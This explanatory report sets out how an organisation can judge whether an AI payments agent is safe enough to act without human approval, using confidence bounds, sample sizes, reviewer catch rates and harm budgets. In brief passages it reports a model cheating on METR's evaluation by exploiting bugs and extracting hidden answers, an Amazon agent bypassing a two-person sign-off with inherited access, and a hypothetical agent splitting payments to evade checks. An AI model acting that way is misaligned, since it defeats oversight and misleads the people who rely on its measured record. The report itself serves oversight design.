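# Minimum detectable effect and observation windows for judging an AI agent's safety record

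## What a trial can say about an agent's error rate

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions in a workflow, such as sending a payment, as well as producing text. An organisation that adopts one usually starts by having a person approve each action before it takes effect. When the organisation later considers whether the agent still needs that approval, the natural evidence is its record of errors over the cases it has handled. The minimum detectable effect and the observation window both limit what the organisation can conclude from that record. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true difference in error rate that a trial of a given size has a stated chance, usually 80%, of detecting. The observation window is the calendar period during which cases enter a trial and their errors have time to surface.

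Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. It handles 800 payments a week, and the company classes 40 of them as high-risk because an error, such as a large transfer to a fraudster, would cause serious or irreversible harm. A clerk now approves each high-risk payment before the agent sends it. The agent's owner, the manager responsible for it, must decide whether to raise its autonomy level (what it may do without prior human approval) so that it can make these payments on its own. The owner will tolerate an error rate of at most 1% in high-risk payments, or about 21 wrong payments a year. To learn whether the agent meets that standard, the owner can run a workflow trial, a planned period in which the agent does real work under stated conditions and someone counts its errors.

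### How autonomy widens without a trial

The owner can also skip the trial and give up approval gradually. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that developers can make autonomy a deliberate design decision instead of letting it rise with an agent's capability. Usage data suggest that, in practice, autonomy depends largely on how familiar users are with the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, many of them in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, roughly 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Anthropic interprets this gradual rise as a steady accumulation of trust, though part of it may only reflect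 users changing Claude Code's default setting, which at the time required approval for every action.

Experienced users interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns, against 5% for users with about ten sessions, so many had probably moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong. That works tolerably well in programming, where a user can run the code and see whether it does what it should, but less well for payments. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in finance may take significant effort, which could slow how quickly trust grows there.

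Later figures make the approvals look less careful. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so a high approval rate alone does not show negligence. But in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command, and the testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so people guarding their own systems may well do better. The decline within a session is stronger evidence of carelessness,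 because the stakes did not change. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code still often approved some type of agent action without close review.

This matters for the payments agent because its owner would consult its approval history first. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes promoting an agent skill by skill as the share of its outputs needing human correction falls. It concedes that a low correction rate can indicate either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. If a clerk notices only one error in four, an agent with a true error rate of 4% will have a recorded rate of 1%.

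The thresholds in circulation also have little evidence to support them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which grades the evidence for common engineering practices, describes a practitioner's article that recommends widening autonomy for a type of action once people approve about 95% of the agent's proposals unmodified. It notes that the article states this threshold without measuring it. If each modification corrected an error, a payments agent could meet the 95% threshold with five times the error rate that its owner tolerates. However, the article keeps irreversible actions under permanent approval, so its rule would probably never let the agent make the high-risk payments without approval.

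### Observed and true error rates

Suppose the owner runs a trial and a careful auditor finds every error. The observed error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of cases in the trial. The true error rate is the share of cases the agent would get wrong over a very long run of similar work, which is the rate the company can expect after the trial. The two can differ a good deal by chance. If an agent's true error rate on high-risk payments is 2% and the trial includes 50 of them, there is a 36% chance of observing no errors, a 37% chance of observing one (a rate of 2%), and a 26% chance of observing two or more (4% or higher).

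The count must also cover the right payments. An agent that mishandled 5% of the high-risk payments and none of the others would make two errors in a week's 800 payments, an overall rate of 0.25%. The owner would see an error rate well below the tolerable 1%, even though the rate for high-risk payments was five times that limit.

Now suppose that the agent handles 50 high-risk payments, a little over a week's supply, and makes no errors. The observed error rate is zero, but this does not show that the true rate is within the 1% limit. An agent with a true error rate of 5.8% would get through 50 payments without an error about one time in twenty, so the result does not rule out that rate at 95% confidence. Statisticians call 5.8% the upper confidence bound, the highest error rate that the observed results do not rule out at the stated confidence. The bound is not an estimate of the agent's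 actual rate, which may be far lower. But if the owner stops requiring approval for these payments because of this result and the rate really is 5.8%, the company will make more than two wrong high-risk payments a week on average.

Fifty payments are also too few for a simpler reason. A single error among them gives an observed rate of 2%, which is twice the tolerable rate, so the trial cannot produce an observed rate between zero and 2%.

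Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that the risk of a complication may be above zero even after a series of operations without one. They urged surgeons to calculate the upper limit of that risk whenever they read a reported rate of zero or had not yet had a disaster in their own practice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a later guide for reviewers of medical evidence, recommends checking any claim that no harm occurred by asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. An agent's owner could ask much the same questions about its clean record.

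*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) reports an unsafe execution rate of 0% over 25 tasks for an AI system whose actions had to pass a layer of checks. Zero in 25 is consistent with any rate up to 11.3%. Without the checks, the AI made two unsafe executions in 25 tasks, but the difference could be due to chance. If the checks had no effect and the two errors fell at random among the 50 runs, both would land in the unchecked runs about one time in four. The design is better evidence than these counts, because the checks intercepted the violations before they reached the application and a reader can examine how the checks work.

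### False passes and false refusals

A trial's decision can be wrong in two ways. It can clear an agent whose error rate is at or above the tolerable rate (a false pass), or hold back an agent whose error rate is acceptable (a false refusal). The more familiar terms, false positive and false negative, are confusing here because their meanings swap depending on which hypothesis the trial is designed to reject.

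Suppose the owner will clear the agent if it makes no errors on 50 high-risk payments. The table shows how agents with different true error rates would fare.

| True error rate | Wrong high-risk payments a year | Chance of no error in 50 payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 10 | 78% |
| 1% | about 21 | 61% |
| 2% | about 42 | 36% |
| 3.2% | about 67 | 20% |
| 5.8% | about 121 | 5% |

Suppose an owner tolerates an error rate of up to 1% and passes an agent only if it makes no errors in 50 cases. An agent with a 2% error rate then has a 36% chance of a false pass, and one with a 0.5% error rate has a 22% chance of a false refusal. Allowing one error cuts the chance of a false refusal for the 0.5% agent to about 3%, but raises the chance of a false pass for the 2% agent to 74%. With 50 cases, changing the number of allowed errors makes one kind of mistake less likely and the other more likely,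 while testing more cases can reduce both.

A test that finds no errors is weaker evidence against a low error rate than against a high one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output from a model. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful prompts, would elicit no harmful output 59.4% of the time if the model's true harm rate were one in a thousand. At a true rate of one in a hundred, this would happen only 0.5% of the time. Whether 520 prompts are enough therefore depends on the harm rate the evaluator needs to rule out.

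### Power and the minimum detectable effect

Power is the chance that a trial detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Suppose the owner wants to distinguish the agent from one that never errs, and counts a single error as detection. With 50 payments and a true error rate of 2%, the power is 64%. It reaches 80% only when the true rate is 3.2%, so the trial's MDE is 3.2 percentage points, more than three times the error rate the owner is willing to accept. The trial may still detect a lower error rate, but the chance of that is below 80%.

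J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, gives the usual conventions of 80% power and a 5% chance of declaring an effect where none exists. In a trial of a school programme, 80% power leaves a 20% chance of missing a benefit of the size sought, but in a trial looking for extra errors by an agent, it leaves the same chance of missing harm. An owner who fears a wrong payment more than a delayed promotion might reasonably ask for 90% power or more, which would require more cases.

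The MDE can also help decide whether a trial is worth running. J-PAL describes two ways to use it: fix the number of cases and calculate what effect the trial could detect, or fix the effect that matters and calculate how many cases the trial needs. The owner should do either calculation before the trial. Kaur includes the MDE in a template for reporting clean results and requires evaluators to specify it in advance, since anyone who picks it afterwards can choose a value that makes the trial look better.

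### Below a ceiling, or no worse than people

"Safe enough" can mean that an agent's error rate is below a fixed ceiling, here 1%, or that it is no higher than the error rate of the clerks who do the work now. An agent can meet one standard and fail the other. If clerks err in 3% of high-risk payments, an agent that errs in 2% improves on them but exceeds the ceiling. If clerks err in only 0.2%, an agent that errs in 0.8% stays under the ceiling but makes four times as many errors as they do.

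Bounding one model's harm rate and comparing two models also require different calculations, and the comparison usually needs more prompts. Kaur calls the first certification and separates it from the power to detect a difference between models. A test that requires no harmful responses to 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of passing a model whose harm rate is 1% or higher. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. The comparison has to allow for sampling error in two unknown rates, both small and close together, whereas certification tests one unknown rate against a fixed threshold.

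The 50-payment mistake can also occur in comparisons. Suppose that the agent makes one error in 50 payments and the clerks make none in another 50. That difference would not be significant on any standard test, but this doesn't show that the agent is as good as the clerks. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference, but never for it. A trial this small would also probably miss a real difference.

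Even a large trial with a clear winner may show only which option makes fewer errors, not whether the winner's error rate is acceptable. When Anthropic ran its automated check on the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, the check blocked 89% of the commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. This leaves little doubt that the check outperforms testers, at least in that setting. But the check also let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, or 11%, and whether that is tolerable depends on how often such commands arise in real work and how much harm each would do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

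## Deciding what counts as an error and how many are tolerable

In a real trial, people disagree about what counts as an error and auditors miss some errors, but the calculations so far have assumed neither happens. Before the trial starts, the owner of the payments agent has to decide which events to count, what to divide them by and which payments belong in the high-risk group. Any of these choices can change the measured error rate severalfold, and an owner who makes them after seeing the results can easily pick definitions that let the agent pass.

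### Harm, wrong actions, near misses and disagreements

The most relevant outcome is actual harm, which here means money the company wrongly pays out and cannot recover. It is also the rarest outcome, and supervision makes it rarer because the clerk stops some wrong payments. An agent that proposes 20 wrong payments a year might cause only four losses while the clerk is there. Those four losses do not show what would happen without the clerk, which is what the owner wants to know.

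A wrong action is a payment made to the wrong supplier, for the wrong amount or twice. It still counts if the clerk intervened to prevent it. Wrong actions are more frequent than losses, but some cost nothing, since a supplier who is paid twice will often return the money. To identify a wrong action, someone also has to establish what the right payment was. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against easier checks, such as whether a command finished normally, because a service may still not work after an agent restarts it. Similarly, a bank may accept a payment that is going to a fraudster.

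A near miss could have led to harm but did not. Suppose the agent pays into a supplier's new bank account without the confirming phone call that company rules require, and the account turns out to be genuine. Auditors call a lapse like this a deviation from a control. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, gives the example of a payment that lacks evidence of approval but may still be properly authorised. It says to expect fewer misstatements in the accounts than deviations. Near misses therefore accumulate faster than harms, but the owner can convert them into a harm rate only if it is known how often a skipped check leads to a loss.

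Disagreement with a reviewer is usually the most frequent outcome and the easiest to record, because the approval log already contains it. However, its rate depends on the reviewer as well as the agent, and it varies greatly with what the reviewer sees. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. Careless approval may explain part of this gap, but a plan also gives people more to object to. Approval can hide errors too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a reviewer who approves every database query after correcting its target. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat a serious error if it ran without the reviewer.

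For the payments agent, the best main outcome is the wrong action, scored on the payment as the agent first proposed it. The owner can record near misses and disagreements as warnings without counting them towards the 1%. The definition also needs a minimum level of seriousness, so that a payment one day late does not count the same as a transfer to a fraudster. Anthropic graded harm in real coding sessions from 0, for a fully reversible local action, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. It used a separate scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A payments trial also needs to separate how harmful a payment was from whether it was authorised, because the agent may correctly pay an invoice that a manager approved by mistake.

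### Units and denominators

An error rate also needs a measure of exposure, which is how much opportunity the agent had to make errors. The owner could count actions, tasks, customers or hours. One payment might take ten actions, such as opening the invoice, matching it to an order and checking the bank details. If each action independently had a 1% chance of spoiling the payment, about 9.6% of payments would go wrong. An agent that meets a 1% limit per action could therefore far exceed a 1% limit per payment.

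The payment is the natural unit here because the owner's limit and the company's losses both relate to payments. Counting by supplier would treat one wrong account number, repeated over six payments, as one failure. Those six errors carry less information than six independent ones, but the company still loses six payments. Counting by hour suits work without separate cases, such as monitoring a network, although the hourly error rate falls whenever the agent has little to do.

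The owner could also weight payments by value. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a European payments regulation, sets out when a payment provider may skip the extra identity check on an online payment. It defines the fraud rate as the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that type over a rolling 90 days. Stolen money counts even if the provider later recovers it. The rate covers both checked and unchecked payments, so a low fraud rate among the checked ones could hide a high rate among the rest. The regulation therefore requires separate records for each exemption. An owner who pooled payments approved by a clerk with payments the agent sent alone would also need separate records for each group.

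Cases that the agent declines or passes to a person can also change the error rate. Suppose it receives 40 high-risk payments, passes ten difficult ones to a clerk and sends the other 30, one of them wrongly. Its error rate is 3.3% of the payments it sent, or 2.5% of those it received. The 3.3% is the better guide to the risk of letting it send payments alone, but the owner should also report the ten it passed on. Passing on hard cases may be good behaviour, and the 3.3% will hold only while the agent keeps doing it.

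The error count should include payments that the clerk rejected. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that leaving out rejected or timed-out proposals makes a system look better by removing failures. If the clerk stops the only two wrong payments out of 40 and the owner calculates the error rate from the 38 that went out, the agent appears to have made no errors.

Readers can also mistake a rate with a narrow denominator for a general one. Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions under its automated check. It examined only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, so neither figure measures how often such harm occurs in ordinary use. Comparing the two rates could also mislead if the systems flagged sessions in the two modes for different reasons.

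Some payments will lack the documents a reviewer needs to judge them. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether treating such items as misstated would change their conclusion and, if it would, to look for other evidence. When the tolerable rate is low, treating even one such payment as an error can change the result, as in a trial that requires 299 payments without an error.

### Criteria for a high-risk case

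Staff must be able to tell whether a payment is high-risk before they know how it turned out. If they can apply the label afterwards, they may label a payment high-risk because it went wrong, which inflates the high-risk error rate, or move an embarrassing failure into the routine group, which lowers it.

According to *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a provider may treat a payment as low-risk only if its amount is below a set threshold, the fraud rate for that type of payment is low enough, and a real-time check finds none of several warning signs. These signs include abnormal spending by the payer, a known fraud scenario and a high-risk location for the payee. A company could adapt this rule by treating a payment as high-risk if it exceeds a certain amount, is the first to a supplier or goes to bank details that changed within the past month.

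Judging errors by the amount alone would miss some serious cases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly documented incidents involving AI agents. Where agents had more autonomy, the incidents included actions that nobody could undo and harm to people who had never used the agent. In one, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Public incident records cannot show how common such failures are, because they leave out the times agents worked without trouble. The incidents still suggest considering whether the company could reverse an error and who it would harm.

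Wang and colleagues also argue that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how much it does before a person is involved again. An error rate measured while a clerk approves each payment is therefore only indirect evidence about the agent working alone. The risk criteria may also be wrong, so someone should check a sample of the 760 routine payments each week. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a sample of unflagged cases include the kinds that screening is most likely to miss.

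### How the scoring rule can change a result

A test by METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how much the scoring of ambiguous cases can affect a result. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

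| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's attempts were the same. Discarding the disputed attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which made that estimate highly uncertain. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, but it had a standard rule for cheating, so it could not choose freely among them.

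Suppose a payments agent makes 100 high-risk payments and pays the wrong supplier twice. In six other cases it pays the right supplier the right amount, but splits the payment in two to stay below the limit that triggers a check. The error rate is 8% if the splits count as errors, 2% if they count as successes and 2.1% if the owner excludes them. They should count as errors, even though the company lost nothing, because an agent that evades checks is a poor candidate for less supervision. But the owner needs to write that rule before the trial, when nobody knows which agent's error rate it will raise.

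### Errors that reviewers miss

Even a clear definition does not help if reviewers overlook the errors it covers. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk and notes that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to recognise a misstatement. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance on the result, but does not make reviewers better at recognising errors.

With a perfect reviewer, 299 payments without an error are enough to rule out a true rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, an agent with a true rate of 1% will show errors at a rate of 0.8%. The owner then needs enough payments, *n*, for the chance of seeing no error at that lower rate to fall to 5%:

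(1 − 0.8 × 0.01)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* = 373.

An owner who stopped at 299 clean payments would have a 9% chance of passing an agent with a 1% error rate, instead of 5%. If reviewers caught half of all errors, the trial would need 598 clean payments. If they caught only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers stopped, it would need about 2,200, more than a year's worth. The formula also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch every error, but paying a fraudulent invoice that closely imitates a real one may be both the most damaging error and the easiest to miss.

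The owner can measure the reviewers' catch rate by planting errors. Someone who is not reviewing payments adds, say, 50 payments with known errors to the queue, makes sure none can be paid out, and counts how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40, the estimate is 80%, but with a sample of only 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 90%. A cautious owner would plan for 66% and collect about 450 clean payments. The planted errors must resemble real ones, since obvious errors would inflate the measured catch rate.

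Double review can estimate how many errors were missed without inventing any. Two people check the same payments without seeing each other's results. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and eight appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught eight of the second's ten, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If that rate holds for all errors, the first reviewer's 12 came from a total of about 15. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so about one error escaped both. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

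This works only if the reviewers miss different things. If a convincing forgery fools both of them, the method will overestimate their catch rate. It also needs a fair number of real errors. An agent with a 1% error rate would have to process about 1,500 payments to produce 15. For rare errors, planted faults are usually more practical, though double review of a sample can show whether the planted faults resemble natural ones.

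Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and mark a correct payment as wrong. If they did so in 1% of cases, a perfect agent would appear to have reached the owner's limit. A second person should therefore check every reported error, which takes little time because there are so few.

### Why reviewers check less

The number of errors a reviewer catches depends partly on how much checking the job allows. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer could catch defects planted in drafts about companies' financial statements. When the reviewer could look up only one line of a statement, it caught about a third of the defects, roughly twice as many as a random lookup would have found. With nine lookups, it caught all of them.

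Under the instructions, each lookup took three minutes and each missed error lost ten hours. Checking every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. According to the paper, the experiment is not direct evidence about people, but the arithmetic creates a problem for any trial of a good agent. At an error rate of 1%, spending those 27 minutes would be worthwhile only if a missed error lost more than 45 hours. A reviewer who saves effort sensibly will therefore check less as the agent improves, just when the owner needs reviewers to catch the few errors that remain.

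There is some evidence that people check AI agents' work less over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenths, comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

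Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, particularly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and they had no direct measure of code quality. The agents received updates during the study and may well have improved. The clerk's approval log alone couldn't distinguish between these explanations either.

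Planted errors let the owner measure the reviewer's catch rate, because the owner knows how many there are. But the catch rate may fall during a trial, as it did over longer sessions in Anthropic's test. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a high volume of work weakens review because people come to trust automated output too much and repeated approval requests wear down their attention. The paper warns that review can weaken long before any particular failure gets through, so one measurement at the start of a trial is not enough. *The Digital Apprentice* recommends periodic checks with planted errors. The owner should spread these over the whole trial and use the resulting catch rate to set the number of clean payments required.

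### From a harm budget to a tolerable rate

Whether an error rate is low enough depends on how often the agent acts. At a 0.5% error rate, an agent that takes 1,000 unattended actions will make five errors on average and has a 99.3% chance of making at least one. That rate is too high at that volume for an owner who cannot accept a single error.

It makes more sense to start from a harm budget, the total harm the organisation will accept over a stated period. Dividing the budget by the average harm per error gives the tolerable number of errors, and dividing that by the number of cases in the period gives the tolerable rate. Suppose a wrong high-risk payment costs the company $20,000 on average after recoveries. With 2,080 such payments a year, the owner's 1% limit allows about 21 errors and $416,000 in losses. If the company can bear only $100,000, it can tolerate five errors a year, a rate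 of 0.24%. For a 90% chance of a year with no wrong high-risk payments, the rate must be about 0.005%, or one payment in 20,000.

The company needs to repeat the calculation whenever its payment volume changes. If it doubles its high-risk payments and keeps the same budget, the tolerable rate halves, and a record that justified autonomy at the old volume may no longer do so.

An average loss can also hide the risk of very large payments. One mistaken transfer of $1 million would use up ten years of a $100,000 annual budget. The PCAOB tells auditors to individually examine any item they judge too risky to leave to sampling, such as one whose misstatement could by itself exceed the tolerable amount. The owner could likewise keep requiring the clerk's approval for payments above a certain size and consider letting the agent act alone only on the rest.

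European regulators set a lower tolerable fraud rate for larger payments. For bank transfers that skip the extra identity check, the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets a maximum rate of 0.015% for payments up to €100, 0.01% up to €250 and 0.005% up to €500. Multiplying each rate by its payment limit gives an expected loss of 1.5 to 2.5 cents, which rises much less than the payment does. These rates cover fraud across a provider's whole business, so the payments agent's owner should not copy them, but could also set a lower maximum error rate for larger payments.

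Auditors tolerate far higher rates. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable when an auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests add assurance. But these limits apply to deviations from controls, many of which do no damage. A 5% limit on wrong high-risk payments would allow 104 of them a year.

### The human error rate as the standard

An owner who struggles to put a price on harm might require the agent to do as well as people. The company already accepts its clerks' mistakes, so at the same volume of work, an agent that makes no more mistakes, and no worse ones, leaves the company no worse off. A stricter standard could cause harm if the clerks kept making mistakes while the company waited for a better agent.

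Many people want AI to do better than humans. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports an informal poll of 44 staff in a hospital radiology department. On average, they would accept errors in 6.8% of AI reports on knee arthritis and 11.3% of human reports. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1% of respondents wanted an AI system for disease screening to outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% wanted the same of a system that supports diagnosis. These preferences show what staff may accept, but they do not by themselves justify a stricter limit for AI.

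Participants in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, an interview study in Sweden, were more forgiving of radiologists than of AI because they saw human error as understandable. Two also worried that AI errors could be catastrophic because they are systematic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. The second reason is stronger for payments, because a clerk who misreads an invoice usually makes one wrong payment, while a flaw in the agent could affect every similar invoice until someone notices. But the company can sometimes correct such a flaw everywhere at once, which it cannot do with human carelessness.

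*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions made by AI* examined how patients with an eye disease ranked ways of deciding on treatment. They cared much more about the error rate and having a second check than about whether a person or an AI decided, and they had almost no preference between a human and an AI checker. These results support holding clerks and agents to the same error limit, but they also suggest that removing the clerk's check would be a drawback even if the error rate stayed the same.

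To use the human standard, the owner must also decide whether to compare the agent with the average clerk or the best one, and must set a non-inferiority margin, the largest amount by which the agent may be worse and still pass. The clerks' error rate may be unknown, since few companies plant errors in their staff's work. To measure it fairly, the owner would have to apply the same definitions and quality of review to clerks and agent.

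More importantly, the agent working alone would replace the current arrangement, in which it proposes each high-risk payment and a clerk now checks it. If the agent errs in 1% of these payments and the clerk catches 80% of the errors, about four wrong payments a year get through. Without the clerk, about 21 would. So even if the agent matched a clerk working alone, removing the approval step would increase the company's losses fivefold.

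For the payments agent, a fixed limit derived from the harm budget is therefore easier to defend. The clerks' error rate is still worth measuring as a check on that limit. If the limit allows far more errors than clerks make working alone, the owner would need a good reason to accept it.

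## How many cases it takes to put a ceiling on an error rate

Once a tolerable error rate is set, the owner can calculate how many high-risk payments the trial needs. The calculations below assume that reviewers catch every error and that an error on one payment doesn't change the chance of an error on another. If reviewers miss some errors, the trial needs more payments.

### Trials with no errors

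An agent that gets each payment wrong with probability *p* gets it right with probability 1 − *p*. The chance of *n* correct payments in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper confidence bound after a clean trial is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

To find how many clean payments a given ceiling requires, the owner solves the same equation for *n*:

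*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For a ceiling of 1% this gives 298.07, which the owner must round up to 299.

A shortcut called the rule of three avoids logarithms. Because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, the number of clean cases needed is about 3/*p*, and the bound after *n* clean cases is about 3/*n*. Kaur traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Eypasch and colleagues, who also credit Hanley, recommend the shortcut for samples of more than 30. It gives 6% after 50 clean payments, against an exact 5.8%, and 30% after ten, against 25.9%. The approximation is always slightly too high, so it never makes an agent look safer than the exact formula would.

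| Ceiling on the error rate | Clean cases needed | Rule of three | Time at 40 high-risk payments a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 | about 1.5 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | about 7.5 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | about 17 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 | over 14 years |

Testing a ceiling ten times lower takes about ten times as many cases. The payments agent's owner can test a 1% ceiling in two months. If the company could bear only $100,000 a year in losses, the ceiling would be 0.24%, and the trial would need about 1,250 error-free payments and last 31 weeks.

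Researchers who test AI systems already plan their samples this way. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that operate networks, uses the rule of three to set the sample size needed to claim a damage rate below 1% at a few hundred runs in each condition. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the exact formula to software that flags AI-written text. An auditor would need to test 2,995 human-written documents without a false alert to show that the software wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of such documents.

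Product settings can fall well short of these numbers. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes software that holds an agent's actions for approval and, by default, can stop asking about a type of action after ten clean approvals in a row. By the paper's calculation, a tolerable error rate of 10% requires 29 clean cases, 5% requires 59 and 2% requires 149. Ten is about a third of the number required for 10% and a fifteenth of the number required for 2%. Some actions, such as access to credentials, always require approval in this software, however long the clean record.

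The required number also depends on the confidence level. A 1% ceiling takes 230 clean payments at 90% confidence and 459 at 99%. Statistical software usually reports two-sided intervals, which divide the 5% chance of a miss between the upper and lower ends. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval therefore leaves only a 2.5% chance of a false pass, and it takes 368 clean payments to bring it down to 1%. The owner is worried only about an error rate that is too high, so a one-sided 95% bound is enough.

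### Trials with a few errors

One error does not make the trial useless. The owner can still calculate an upper bound by asking which error rate would make a result this good or better happen only 5% of the time. For *k* errors in *n* payments, the bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of *k* or fewer errors is 5%. With one error, that means adding the chance of no errors to the chance of exactly one:

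(1 − *p*)^*n* + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = 0.05.

At an error rate of 1%, an agent that makes 473 payments has a 0.9% chance of making no errors and a 4.1% chance of making one, a total of just under 5%. A trial with one error therefore needs 473 payments to support the same 1% ceiling as 299 payments without any. A trial with two errors needs 628 payments, and one with three needs 773. This is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound after the two statisticians who introduced it in 1934.

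Each error raises the number of payments needed by less than many people would expect. The first adds 174 payments, a little over four weeks' work, and the next two add 155 and 145. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates the equivalent figures for a 5% ceiling at 90% confidence, in tests of control software that learned by trial and error. The test needs 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. At 95% confidence, those numbers would rise to 59, 93 and 124.

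A single error in a long record can be evidence that the agent's error rate is low. Kaur compares two possible harm rates for an AI model, 1% and 0.5%, using a test of 520 prompts. Exactly one harmful response is nearly seven times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would usually produce about five. An owner who treats any error as proof that the agent is unsafe would misread this result.

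### Errors per hour or mile

Some work has no separate cases to count. The owner of an agent that monitors a network around the clock might instead count wrongful shutdowns per hour, and the operator of a self-driving truck might count crashes per mile. The calculation is much the same. Suppose errors occur at an average rate of *λ* per hour. If we divide each hour into many short intervals, each with a tiny chance of an error, the chance of no error in *T* hours approaches e^(−*λT*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *λT* ≈ 3, so the upper bound on *λ* after *T* hours without an error is about 3/*T*.

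If errors occur, the number at the top of the fraction rises to 4.74 after one error, 6.30 after two and 7.75 after three. These values come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that occur at a constant average rate. To support a ceiling of one wrongful shutdown per 1,000 hours, the network agent would need about 3,000 hours with no error, or 125 days of continuous operation. With one error, it would need about 4,740 hours. Supporting a ceiling of one serious crash per million miles would take about three million miles without a serious crash.

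The same numbers can be used for a quick check when counting cases. For one error in 50 payments, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.74/50, or 9.5%, close to the exact 9.1%.

The Poisson formula treats 3,000 hours from one agent and 300 hours from each of ten agents as the same amount of exposure. That is reasonable only if the hours are alike and the agents are about equally busy.

### The cost to safe agents

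Before the trial starts, the owner can turn any of these combinations into an acceptance plan by fixing the number of payments and the number of errors allowed. Each plan in the table below gives an agent with a 1% error rate just under a 5% chance of passing, but the plans differ in how likely agents with lower error rates are to pass.

| Payments | Errors allowed | Time needed | Pass chance if true rate is 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
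|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 7.5 weeks | 74% | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 12 weeks | 92% | 76% | 32% | 5% |
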